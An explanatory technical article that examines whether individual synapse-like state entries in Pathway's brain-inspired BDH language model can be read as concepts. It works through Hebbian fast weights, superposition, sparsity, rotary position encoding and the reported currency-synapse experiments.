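# Can single synapses in a brain-inspired language model be read as concepts?

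## Background: connections, activity and concepts in a neural network

Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, is a language model that the company Pathway published in September 2025. Its designers describe it as a network of artificial neurons that keeps its short-term memory on the connections between them. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few of these connections, called synapses, grow stronger whenever the text mentions a currency or a country. If that holds up, a person could learn something about the text the model has been processing from a single number, the strength of one synapse.

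The claim belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute and how. Its researchers disagree about which part of a network is worth trying to interpret.

### Neurons and trained weights

A neural network is a calculation that repeats one small step many times. Its basic unit, the neuron, holds one number at a time, and that number is the neuron's activity. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the other.

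In a simple example, neurons A and B both feed into neuron C. The weight from A to C is 0.5 and the weight from B to C is −1. If A has an activity of 4 and B an activity of 1, then C receives 4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 1. C then passes this sum through a simple function. A common choice keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so here C has an activity of 1. If B's activity rises to 3, C receives −1 and its activity becomes 0.

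During training, the network makes predictions on examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A large model has billions of these trained weights.

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Even a simple prediction can take several steps. In the programming language Python, for example, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how one small model predicts the correct closing mark. One neuron in an early layer is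 active on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later layer uses the first neuron to find where the string opened and copies the second neuron's value to the point where the string has to close. The copying step is attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

### Numbers that change while the model reads

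The trained weights are the same for every text, but the model computes activity afresh for each token. It must also carry some information from one token to the next. Otherwise, it couldn't match a closing quotation mark to an opening one from earlier in the text. Engineers call this carried-over information the state.

Architectures differ in where they keep their state. The Transformer, the standard design for language models, stores two lists of numbers for every token it has read, so its state grows with the text. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into one list of fixed length. A third option is to keep the state on the connections between neurons.

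That option goes back to 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons in the brain strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In the arithmetic version of Hebb's rule, the connection grows at each step by the product of the two neurons' activities. Suppose the connection from A to C starts at 0. On the first token, A has activity 2 and C has activity 1, so the connection rises to 2. On the second, A has activity 0 and C has activity 3, so the connection stays at 2. On the third, both have activity 1, so it rises to 3. The connection is then a crude running record of how often, and how strongly, A and C have been active together in this text.

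Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection two weights. A slow weight held long-term knowledge, and a fast weight held temporary knowledge and decayed towards zero. The connection's effective strength was the sum of the two. Their network first learned 100 random associations and then five new ones, which damaged its memory of the first 100. When they retrained it on some of the old associations, even as few as a tenth, the others at first recovered almost as well as the retrained ones, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage.

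In that experiment the same training algorithm changed both kinds of weight, only at different speeds. According to a review by Irie and Gershman (2025), *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, networks that learn how to change their own fast weights arrived in the early 1990s. Jürgen Schmidhuber's work from those years, including a 1993 paper, is the usual reference. In the simplest version the table of fast weights W changes at each token t by

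W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ, with W(0) = 0,

where k(t) and v(t) are two lists of activities that the trained weights compute from the current token. Multiplied out, this is Hebb's rule applied to every pair at once: the entry linking item i of the first list to item j of the second grows by k(i) × v(j). The trained weights decide what to write, and the fast weights hold it. The design is closer to ordinary language models than it looks. Irie and Gershman show that a Transformer computes exactly the same thing as such a network if one removes the softmax from its attention, the function that sharpens the scores for earlier tokens and makes them add up to one.

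A state entry is one entry in a table like W. BDH has one for every ordered pair of neurons, so a thousand neurons have a million state entries. Its designers call each one a synapse. The biological word can mislead, since a BDH synapse starts again from zero with each new text.

A state entry can respond to a topic, meaning that its value goes up when the topic comes up. A trained weight has the same value in a speech about the euro as in a recipe, and only its effect varies from text to text. A claim to have "read" a trained weight therefore has to rest on evidence other than changes in its value.

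### Concepts, and parts that mix them

Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The quotation-mark detector may be monosemantic, since it has a single describable job in the string-closing task, but Gao and colleagues found that only some of the parts they examined kept exactly one meaning across all the text the model had trained on. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

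The best-known explanation for why training would produce this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mix of activity across several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several concepts.

An example with two neurons and three concepts shows the problem this causes. Suppose currencies activate neuron 1, dogs activate neuron 2, and rain activates both at 0.7. Another neuron, the currency detector, should respond only to currencies. It can do so with a weight of 1 from neuron 1 and −1 from neuron 2, again with negative sums set to zero.

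| The text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum reaching the detector | Detector's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| currencies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| rain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| currencies and dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of −1 keeps the detector from responding to rain, which activates neuron 1 at 0.7. Dogs leave neuron 1 at zero, so the detector would stay silent for them even without this weight. But someone who looked at the weight in isolation, and had seen neuron 2 respond to dogs, would wrongly conclude that dogs count as evidence against currencies. To understand the weight's purpose, a reader has to know all three concepts and both weights.

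In the last row, currencies and dogs turn up together and the detector misses the currency. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this crosstalk "interference". They found that small networks learn representations with this interference when concepts are rare enough. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

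The same toy example is more encouraging for reading connections, because a pair of neurons can be more specific than either neuron alone. Under Hebb's rule, the state entry for neurons 1 and 2 grows by the product of their activities, which is 0 for currencies, 0 for dogs and 0.49 for rain. The entry therefore picks out rain, even though each neuron is polysemantic. It is not foolproof, since currencies and dogs together would raise it by 1.

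Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is in large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks but said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. Cammarata now argues that the field misread its early evidence, and that architectural problems and weak tools made the neurons of that era's image models look more tangled than they were. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise present the neurons of a language model as units that a person can describe concisely. If they are right, the case against reading single neurons is much weaker, and reading single connections may be somewhat less appealing as a result.

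### Two kinds of sparsity

People who work on readable networks often call them sparse, which can refer to two different properties. In an activation-sparse network, few neurons are active at a time, and the active ones change from token to token. In a weight-sparse network, most trained weights are exactly zero, so most possible connections are missing whatever the text. In the earlier example with A, B and C, a high value of B sets C's activity to zero for one token, while deleting the connection from B to C would set the weight of that connection to zero permanently.

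BDH's activations are sparse. Kosowski and colleagues report that about 5% of neurons are active in one of the model's two main lists of activity, even though they used no training penalty to encourage this. They credit this sparsity for the selectivity of the synapses. That is plausible because Hebb's rule changes a connection in proportion to the product of two neurons' activities, which is zero unless both are active. If 5% of neurons were active on each side, independently, the connection would change for only one pair in 400 at a given token.

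The models of Gao and colleagues are weight-sparse, and in the sparsest, about one trained weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models are also mildly activation-sparse, with one activity in four allowed to be nonzero, which is partly why people confuse the two properties. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, explains that a neuron in an ordinary dense network connects to thousands of others, while one in these models connects to a few dozen.

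Activation sparsity is also a matter of degree. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous forum author inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons ordinary models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9% or less. In Gemma 3, a family of dense open models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. So a low share of active neurons does not by itself set BDH apart from a dense Transformer, though BDH's 5% is much lower. The measurements also differ somewhat, since the Gemma figures count only the neurons needed to stay within the error limit, while the BDH figure counts every active neuron.

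### What it could mean to read a part as a concept

The weakest claim linking part of a network to a concept is that the part responds to the concept, meaning its value tends to be higher when the concept is present. This is easy to test by comparing sentences that contain the concept with sentences that don't. Kosowski and colleagues found their synapses this way, searching the state for entries whose values separated the two sets. But a synapse can pass this test by tracking something that often accompanies the concept. A synapse that tracked numerals, for example, would probably do well on sentences about currencies, because people tend to mention money in amounts.

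On a stronger reading, the part must also respond to nothing else. Testing this requires text of every kind, because a part can look monosemantic when the comparison leaves out its other triggers.

On the strongest reading, the model also uses the part for that concept. Showing that a value closely follows the topic cannot establish this, because a value can track something without affecting the output. The usual test is ablation, in which the experimenter sets the part to zero or to its average value and checks how the predictions change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, build this test into their definition of a readable trained weight. The weight must have a short description of the contexts in which it matters, and removing it has to harm predictions in those contexts and leave predictions in other contexts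 unchanged. The condition on other contexts excludes descriptions so broad that they would fit anything.

What a neuron responds to can also differ from its use in a less obvious way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". The neuron fails the demand that a part respond to one thing only, yet it has a readable use, so the order of strength does not always hold in practice.

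The question for BDH is whether a single synapse responds only to one concept, such as currencies, and whether that response helps the model predict the next token.

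## How the Dragon Hatchling model keeps its memory on pairs of neurons

Whether a synapse can stand for a concept depends on how it gets its value and how the model uses it. Kosowski and colleagues explain the mechanism through an analogy with logic, in which each neuron is a fact and its activity is the current degree of belief in that fact. A connection from neuron i to neuron j is a rule of the form "if i, then j", and its strength, σ(i, j), sets how much an active i adds to the evidence for j. The trained weights are a fixed set of such rules, and the synapses are a second set that the model updates at each token using Hebb's rule. The analogy is loose because a synapse's value is a bias towards considering one conclusion over others, and is never simply true or false.

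The design also gives the model a large memory for its size. A classical recurrent network with n neurons needs about n² trained weights but carries only n numbers from one token to the next. If the memory is stored on pairs of neurons, the state also has about n² numbers. Kosowski and colleagues believe that this balance between weights and state matters for reasoning and may be part of why Transformers succeed, though they don't test the idea directly.

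### Four rounds in every layer

BDH has two lists of activity, x and y. Both lists cover the same neurons, so each neuron has an x activity and a y activity, and neither can be negative. For each token, the model works through a series of layers, usually eight. Every layer has its own table of synapses and goes through four rounds, which Kosowski and colleagues call "the equations of reasoning":

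1. **Reading the synapses.** Each neuron that is active in x sends a signal through its synapses, in proportion to its activity and to the strength of each synapse. The signals that reach a neuron add up to a temporary number, a. The synapses also fade a little.
2. **Updating the synapses.** If one neuron was active in y in the previous layer and another is active in x now, the synapse for that pair grows by the product of the two activities.
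3. **Computing y.** The temporary numbers pass through trained connections, some of which excite the receiving neuron and some of which inhibit it. If excitation wins, the model multiplies the surplus by the neuron's x activity, and the result is its new y activity. Otherwise its y activity is zero.
4. **Computing x.** The new y activities pass through another set of trained connections, and the surplus of excitation over inhibition gives the x activities for the next layer.

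With eight layers, a token takes 32 rounds. The model then converts the result of the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

Pathway's *From attention to synapses* (2026) derives nearly the same model by simplifying a Transformer instead. In ordinary attention, the model compares the current token's "query" with a "key" for each earlier token, and retrieves the "values" stored with the keys that match best. Pathway drops the softmax, uses x as both query and key, and uses the previous layer's y as the value. The memory is then a table whose rows and columns both correspond to neurons. Pathway cautions that the same change would reduce an ordinary Transformer's capacity, because its keys and queries are short, dense lists of numbers. The construction depends on x being very long, mostly zero and never negative.

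### One synapse, worked by hand

In compact form, the rules for token t and layer l are:

σ(t, l) = (σ(t−1, l) + (y(t, l−1) x(t, l)ᵀ) ⊙ G_s) U

x(t, l) = x(t, l−1) + (G_x y(t, l−1))⁺

y(t, l) = (G_y σ(t−1, l) x(t, l))⁺ ⊙ x(t, l)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x(t, l) and y(t, l) are the two lists of n activities, and σ(t, l) is the n × n table of synapses.
- y xᵀ is the table of Hebbian products, with a row for each y activity and a column for each x activity.
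- ⊙ multiplies two lists or two tables entry by entry.
- (…)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers call this function ReLU.
- G_x and G_y are tables of trained connections between neurons. Each is an excitatory table minus an inhibitory one.
- G_s is a further table, which determines which pairs have a synapse and how fast each synapse grows.
- U changes the stored state between tokens. In the simplest case it makes every synapse fade by a fixed proportion.

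Suppose U multiplies each synapse by 0.9 at every token and G_s is 1 everywhere. Take the synapse that links neuron A's y activity to neuron C's x activity.

| Token | y of A | x of C | Synapse before | Amount added | Synapse after fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

At the second token, A is silent in y, so the synapse only fades.

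Now suppose C has an x activity of 0.5 at the fourth token. The synapse contributes 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 to A's temporary number. If A has a trained connection of strength 2 to neuron B, B receives 0.56. The model multiplies this by B's x activity to get B's y activity. If B's x activity is 0.5, its y activity is 0.28. If B's x activity is zero, its y activity is also zero, however strong the synapse is. So the synapse can affect the output only when C is active again, and only through neurons that are already active in x. The model reads the value left by earlier tokens before it adds the current token's contribution.

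The paper by Kosowski and colleagues is inconsistent about which way later signals travel across the synapse that A and C have strengthened. In its list of rules, they travel from A to C, as the "if A, then C" analogy suggests, but in its matrix equations they travel from C to A. Under the equations, when C becomes active in x again, the model retrieves the y activity that went with C before. The example above follows the equations because Pathway's derivation and the published code agree with them. Such a synapse works more like an association in memory than a rule of inference.

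### The compressed version that researchers train

The paper's experiments use a restricted version called BDH-GPU, named after the graphics processors that train most language models. Kosowski and colleagues knew how to train some of the alternative designs only on ordinary processors, and they estimate that using BDH-GPU instead reduces cost and time by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

In BDH-GPU, every pair of neurons has a synapse, so G_s is 1 everywhere. The model also replaces the two large trained tables with products of smaller ones:

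G_x = D_x E and G_y = D_y E

E compresses a list of n activities into a list of d numbers, where d is 256 in practice. D_x and D_y expand such a list back to n. The formula for y then contains the product E σ. Since the model uses the synapses only after E has compressed them, it has no need to store them separately. It can compress each update first and add up the compressed versions:

ρ = E σ

This works because multiplying a sum by E gives the same result as multiplying each part by E and then adding. To keep training stable, BDH-GPU also uses layer normalisation, written LN, which shifts and rescales a list so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The full equations are:

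ρ(t, l) = (ρ(t−1, l) + LN(E y(t, l−1)) x(t, l)ᵀ) U

x(t, l) = x(t, l−1) + (D_x LN(E y(t, l−1)))⁺

y(t, l) = (D_y LN(ρ(t−1, l) x(t, l)))⁺ ⊙ x(t, l)

With normalisation, ρ = E σ no longer holds exactly, because normalisation rescales each token's contribution separately before it is added to the total. A token with weak y activity can therefore contribute as much to ρ as one with strong activity.

The compression loses information about individual synapses. Suppose neuron C has a synapse of 0.56 with neuron A and one of 0.2 with neuron B, and one row of E gives A a factor of 0.5 and B a factor of −1. The stored number is 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.2 = 0.08. It would be the same if C had a synapse of 0.16 with A and none with B. The real model stores 256 such sums for each neuron, which narrows the possibilities but is far too few to determine all of the neuron's synapses. Different tables of synapses can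 therefore leave the model in exactly the same state, which complicates any claim that it uses one particular synapse.

The model in which Kosowski and colleagues found their currency and country synapses has 49,152 neurons, a d of 256, eight layers and four heads. (A head is a group of neurons whose attention results the model normalises separately.) Each layer has 49,152² synapses, one for each ordered pair of neurons, or about 2.4 billion. The stored state has 49,152 × 256 numbers per layer, or about 12.6 million, which is 192 times fewer. At four bytes per number, the stored state takes about 50 megabytes per layer, while the full table would take nearly 10 gigabytes. The tables E, D_x and D_y hold about 38 million trained weights in total, and all eight layers share them.

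So anyone who wants to look at a synapse has to calculate it separately. Kosowski and colleagues record the activities while the model processes a text and then apply

σ(t−1, l) = Σ y(τ, l−1) x(τ, l)ᵀ U^(t−τ), summed over all earlier tokens τ.

In an online discussion of the paper, Kosowski and colleagues recommend that other researchers also train BDH-GPU first and then use the equations to see the synapses and the graph.

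The published code differs from the equations, in which x is a running total across the layers. In the code listing in Kosowski and colleagues' appendix, the model computes x afresh in each layer and keeps the running total in the compressed list that it writes into memory. That list starts with the token itself and adds the output of every layer so far, but the formula for σ includes only the y activity of the previous layer. The synapse model probably used this code, since Kosowski and colleagues say the listing is enough to reproduce their results. If so, the recovered synapses reflect only the newest part of what went into the state. When a reader of the discussion asked why the code and the equations looked so different, the reply was that all variants should lead to the same qualitative conclusions about interpretability. That expectation may be right, but a comparison of synapses across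 variants would be better evidence.

### Why a synapse can change sign

Recovered synapses are often negative because of rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common method for making attention depend on how far back a token is. Growth and fading alone could never take a synapse below zero, since neither x nor y can be negative. Kosowski and colleagues combine RoPE with fading in their basic design. Their code listing calls a RoPE function but doesn't define it.

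The code released by Pathway (2025) contains the missing function. The function groups neighbouring neurons into pairs and treats each pair's two x activities as the coordinates of a point on a plane. It rotates the point around the origin by an angle that grows with the token's position. The code rotates only x, not the values that the model writes into memory, and it has no fading.

Say that C is the first neuron of its pair and D is the second. At some token, A has a y activity of 0.8, C has an x activity of 0.5 and D is silent. The model adds 0.4 for the pair A and C. If the pair rotates by an angle θ per token, then k tokens later

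- the synapse for A and C is 0.4 × cos(kθ), and
- the synapse for A and D is −0.4 × sin(kθ).

In Pathway's code, the fastest pair rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token. At that speed, the synapse for A and C is about 0.22 after one token, −0.17 after two and −0.40 after three. The synapse for A and D is −0.34 after one token, although D has never been active. Someone who looked only at the synapse for A and D would see a strong negative response to whatever A and C have in common, even though that synapse involves D instead of C.

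The information is still there, since the square root of the sum of the two synapses' squares remains 0.4 at every step. It is therefore natural to read both synapses of a fast pair together. Several updates made at different times can still cancel each other out, because each has rotated by a different angle.

This problem is much smaller for slow pairs. The slowest rotate about 65,000 times more slowly than the fastest, and half of all pairs take at least 400 tokens to make a quarter turn. The model in the synapse study reads text one byte at a time, mostly one letter in English, so 400 tokens is around 70 words. Within a sentence, synapses on the slow half of the neurons behave almost exactly like the simple Hebbian counters in the earlier example, without the fading.

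To draw the synapses of one head as a network, Kosowski and colleagues removed all negative entries and then the smallest positive ones. In the remaining network, a few neurons had very many connections and many had few. This method gives a reasonable picture of the state at one moment, but on the fastest pairs a synapse can appear in the picture at one token and be gone three tokens later, even if the topic of the text hasn't changed.

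### Synapses, trained weights and the recovered graph

Descriptions of BDH use the word "connection" for several things, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

| | What it links | Does it change during a text? | How researchers get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse in σ | a neuron's y activity to a neuron's x activity | yes, at every token | calculate it from recorded activity |
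| Entry of D_x E | one neuron to another | no | multiply two tables of trained weights |
| Trained weight in E, D_x or D_y | a neuron to one of 256 intermediate numbers | no | read it directly from the model |

The currency and country synapses belong to the first row. The entries of D_x E form a different network, which shows which neurons excite which others regardless of the text. No single trained weight links two neurons, because everything that passes between neurons goes through the 256 intermediate numbers.

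Kosowski and colleagues examined the table D_x E in a model with 24 million trained weights and 32,768 neurons in four heads. They split it into 16 blocks, one for each combination of heads, and describe in detail one block that covers the 8,192 neurons of a single head. Of its roughly 67 million entries, only 46,820 are above 1.2, the threshold they chose, or fewer than six connections per neuron. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) gives the same number of connections but describes the 8,192 neurons as the whole model.

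The remaining graph has high modularity, meaning that its neurons form clusters with more connections inside them than chance would predict. As the threshold drops and more connections come in, random graphs and products of random tables quickly lose this property, but the trained graph keeps it until well over a million connections are included. The number of connections per neuron is heavy-tailed, with a few hubs and many neurons that have only a handful. Pathway stresses that this structure appears in training without enforced regularisation, and compares it to that of the brain and the World Wide Web.

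The threshold of 1.2 rests on an argument about noise. Since D_x E passes everything through 256 numbers, it can't reproduce an arbitrary graph on thousands of neurons. Kosowski and colleagues treat it as an approximation of an ideal table that the model would have learned without this bottleneck. Each entry is then the sum of four parts:

- excitation that belongs to the ideal table,
- inhibition that belongs to the ideal table,
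- noise from the compression, which is roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero, and
- a learned correction, probably negative on average, which helps the ReLU to remove the noise.

Only the first part is likely to produce values far above the noise, so a very large positive entry probably reflects a real connection, while a small entry could be a real connection or just noise. The measured entries are consistent with this. Their distribution has a longer tail on the positive side, which starts to stand out from the noise at about 1.2.

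This is a good argument for trusting the large positive entries, but a weaker one for ignoring the rest. Kosowski and colleagues found that the large negative entries also form clusters, which suggests that they carry signal too, and say they have no convincing way to separate inhibition from the learned correction. In all five models they trained from different random starts, one of the four heads on the input side had no long positive tail and appeared to serve inhibition, and they left it out of the analysis. The model computes with every entry, and hundreds of small ones can add up to more than a single large one. A path through the recovered graph therefore shows where strong signals can travel but may miss much of what determines a particular prediction.

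### Why few neurons are active

A synapse grows only when both of its neurons are active, so sparse activity makes updates rare. If a neuron is active in y at 5% of tokens, each of its synapses is updated every 20 tokens on average, or less often if the other neuron is often silent. The model was trained without L1 regularisation, the usual penalty for encouraging sparsity. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the ReLU, together with the model's dimensions and its attention over a very long list.

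The ReLU explains only part of the sparsity. In the published code, the trainable weights start out random and are as likely to be negative as positive. About half of the sums that go into x are therefore negative at first, and the ReLU sets those activities to zero. For y, the model applies a second ReLU and multiplies the result by x, so about a quarter of neurons should be active in y before training begins. Training must account for the fall from 25% to about 5%.

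The multiplication also means that y can never have more active neurons than x, since a neuron that is inactive in x is inactive in y too. In the equations, x also tends to be less sparse because each layer adds to it and never subtracts from it, so a neuron that becomes active for a token stays active through the remaining layers. The listed code computes x afresh in each layer, so only the first effect applies there.

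Kosowski and colleagues are inconsistent about which list the 5% describes. Their summary of results gives it for y, while their implementation notes give it for x. Both could be true only if almost every neuron active in x was also active in y. The figure for y is better supported, because they also measured y separately in a small experiment.

That experiment used a model with 65,536 neurons and four layers, trained on a single artificial task. Each input started with a fixed sequence of 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons were active in y while the word was new. Once the word was repeating and the model could predict the next letter, the share fell to about 2.5%. The drop was largest among neurons in the slow-rotating half, whose synapses hold a steady value longest.

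Pathway concludes from this that BDH changes its state little when a text is repetitive, which would make it well suited to very long inputs. One artificial task is weak evidence for such a general claim. If the pattern holds for ordinary text, a synapse will change most when the input is unexpected, and the tenth mention of the euro in a speech may change it much less than the first.

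## The view that single synapses carry concepts

Pathway argues that synapses can be read as concepts because of where BDH keeps its memory. A Transformer stores what it has read by position, so a mention of the pound ends up in a different entry in every text, and each entry is a dense list of numbers. In BDH, the synapse for a given pair of neurons has the same place in every text. If a synapse grows whenever a text mentions money, an observer can check it in the next text by reading one number. Kosowski and colleagues call this interpretability of state and say it goes beyond reading neurons or trained weights.

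A synapse can also keep information that a neuron soon loses. The model in the synapse study reads one byte at a time, so a neuron that is active on the last letter of "pound" may be inactive a letter later, while the synapse can hold its value for the rest of the sentence. Reading synapses could therefore show what the model has retained from the text so far, whereas reading neurons shows what it is processing at the moment.

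Pathway's *Why search for a brain-inspired network?* (2026) lists identifiable connections, with strengths that carry meaning, among its design requirements for the model. It cites simulations of the fruit fly brain in which researchers reproduced walking, grooming and feeding largely from a map of the fly's wiring. These simulations are good evidence that connections matter, but weaker evidence that synapses store memory, because the wiring map is fixed and so corresponds to BDH's trained weights.

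Kosowski and colleagues also argue that because BDH's activities are never negative, a list of them can describe a mixture of concepts, each present to some degree, in which no concept cancels another. BDH's attention also separates mixtures with different peaks very sharply. Suppose 10,000 neurons share a total activity of 1. In one list, a single neuron has 0.1 and the others split the remaining 0.9 equally. In a second list, a different neuron has the 0.1. The two lists are about 90% identical, but their match, the sum of the products of their entries, is only about 0.0001, against 0.01 for either list matched with itself. The model would therefore retrieve a memory stored under the first list about 100 times more weakly with the second list than with the first.

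This pushes training toward representing an important concept with a few strongly active neurons. Kosowski and colleagues assume that language suits such a representation, but whether training produces one for currencies is an empirical question.

### The currency and country synapses

The evidence comes from a model that Kosowski and colleagues trained on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with translations. The training text was a continuous stream of sentences, each followed by its translation, with short markers for the two languages. The model had to predict every byte of both, so it learned to translate as well as to continue a text. Training covered 1.9 billion bytes, about one pass through English paired with Spanish, Portuguese and French. The model trained on stretches of 2,048 bytes and carried its memory from each stretch to the next.

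Kosowski and colleagues then calculated the synapses of head 0 in layer 5. A head has 12,288 neurons, or about 151 million pairs. They picked out a few synapses by comparing sentences with and without a concept. They describe two, which they named the currency synapse and the country synapse. The currency synapse grows when a particular neuron is active in y in layer 4 and another is active in x in layer 5.

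To illustrate the two synapses, the paper prints several sentences and marks where each synapse's value changed by more than a small threshold. One sentence mentions Belgium, the Japanese yen, the Canadian dollar and the euro. Another, about the US dollar rising against the British pound, appears in English with a French translation, and in French, Spanish and Portuguese with English translations. The values change abruptly after the relevant words.

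The pound is the most informative case, because the same synapse responds to "British Pound" and "livre sterling", which have no word in common. "Dollar" looks much the same in all four languages, so a synapse could be responding to its spelling alone. The examples are less useful for telling the two synapses apart, because almost every currency in them appears with a country's name.

Kosowski and colleagues also tested the currency synapse on 100 sentences written by ChatGPT, 50 about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every sentence in one set with every sentence in the other, giving 2,500 pairs. The currency sentence had the higher synapse value in about 95% of pairs (U = 2,368), counting any ties as half. If the synapse had no relation to the topic, the probability of a result at least this lopsided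 would be below 10⁻¹⁴.

The paper reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard formula, 2 × 2,368 / 2,500 − 1, gives 0.89. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but with either figure the synapse separates these two sets of sentences strongly, whatever else might raise its value. That is impressive for a single synapse in a small model, even allowing for the search over 151 million candidates.

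The paper doesn't specify which of a synapse's values represents a sentence, such as the last or the highest. The choice could matter because rotary position encoding can shrink a synapse's value or reverse its sign after the words that raised it have passed. Kosowski and colleagues report no comparable test for the country synapse, so the evidence for that one is limited to the printed examples. In the online discussion of the paper, they said they planned to release notebooks with the synapse experiments, which would help settle such details.

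### Why a pair can be more selective than its neurons

A synapse can be selective even if neither of its neurons is monosemantic, as in the earlier example with currencies, dogs and rain. Suppose neuron A is active in y for currencies and fishing quotas, and neuron C is active in x for currencies and country names. Out of 10,000 tokens, 100 concern currencies, 200 fishing quotas and 400 countries. For simplicity, assume that currencies never overlap with the other two. If quotas and countries overlap only by chance, they share about 200 × 400 / 10,000 = 8 tokens.

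| What an observer watches | Active tokens | Currency tokens among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Neuron C | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Both together, with chance overlap | 108 | 100 | 93% |
| Both together, if a quarter of quota tokens also concern countries | 150 | 100 | 67% |

If the neurons' other triggers overlap only by chance, two mediocre currency detectors combine into a good one. The benefit shrinks if those triggers tend to occur together. Fishing quotas are negotiated between countries, so the two topics probably appear together in parliamentary debates, and the last row may be more accurate there. The best pairs would be neurons that share only the concept of interest.

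The calculation describes when a synapse grows, but an observer sees only the total. One token with activities of 0.8 and 0.5 adds 0.4 to a synapse. Ten tokens with activities of 0.2 and 0.2 each add the same amount in total, if fading and rotation are negligible. A moderately high value could therefore come from one clear mention of a currency or from a series of weak joint activations on text about something else.

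Kosowski and colleagues plot the activity of the currency synapse's two neurons beside the synapse itself, but they don't report how well either neuron alone separates the 100 test sentences. Comparing each neuron with the synapse would show how much the pairing contributes. If one neuron does almost as well, the synapse adds memory but little selectivity. Pathway's own account makes this a real possibility. In deriving the model, Pathway describes BDH's neurons as already specialised, "in the sense of monosemanticity", because they are so rarely active.

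### Supporting evidence from other experiments

Kosowski and colleagues found, using repeated words, that activity drops on predictable text. This indirectly supports the view, because a synapse should pick up less irrelevant growth on such text. The currency examples fit this pattern. Changes tend to be small while the model processes the translation of a sentence it has just read, and a translation is fairly predictable from its source. However, none of this shows what a given synapse responds to. The small changes also mean that an observer should watch a synapse's level and not just its sudden rises.

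Kosowski and colleagues also merged two models and take the result as a sign that BDH keeps concepts separate. They made two copies of an English–Spanish model of 24,576 neurons, then trained one further on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese. They joined the copies by placing their neurons side by side, which gave a model of 49,152 neurons. They averaged the few parameters that don't belong to particular neurons, such as those that produce predictions.

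The table gives the prediction error (loss) on each translation task, with no training after the merger. Lower is better, and an English language model achieves about 0.65 without using the source sentence.

| Model | Spanish to English | French to English | Portuguese to English | English to Spanish | English to French | English to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
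| French copy | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| Portuguese copy | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.79 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Merged | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The merged model translates into English almost as well as each specialist model. It does much worse translating from English, and it mixes Spanish, French and Portuguese, sometimes within a sentence. It once translated "This is a clear statement" into French as "C'está uma declaração clare." Kosowski and colleagues report that a small amount of training on all the language pairs restored its use of all three languages.

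Two sets of neurons can work together without joint training, which is striking. Both copies come from the same original, so they began with the same code for passing information through the 256 intermediate numbers. That shared code could explain much of the success, whether or not individual neurons stand for separate concepts. Merging models that started from different random weights would be a harder test.

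The experiment has even less to do with synapses. Joining two equal groups of neurons quadruples the number of pairs, and half of those pairs connect neurons from different groups. Hebb's rule starts changing the synapses between these neurons as soon as the merged model reads a text, although the neurons never trained together. A useful follow-up would be to find a currency synapse in the original model and test whether its counterparts in the merged model still respond to currencies.

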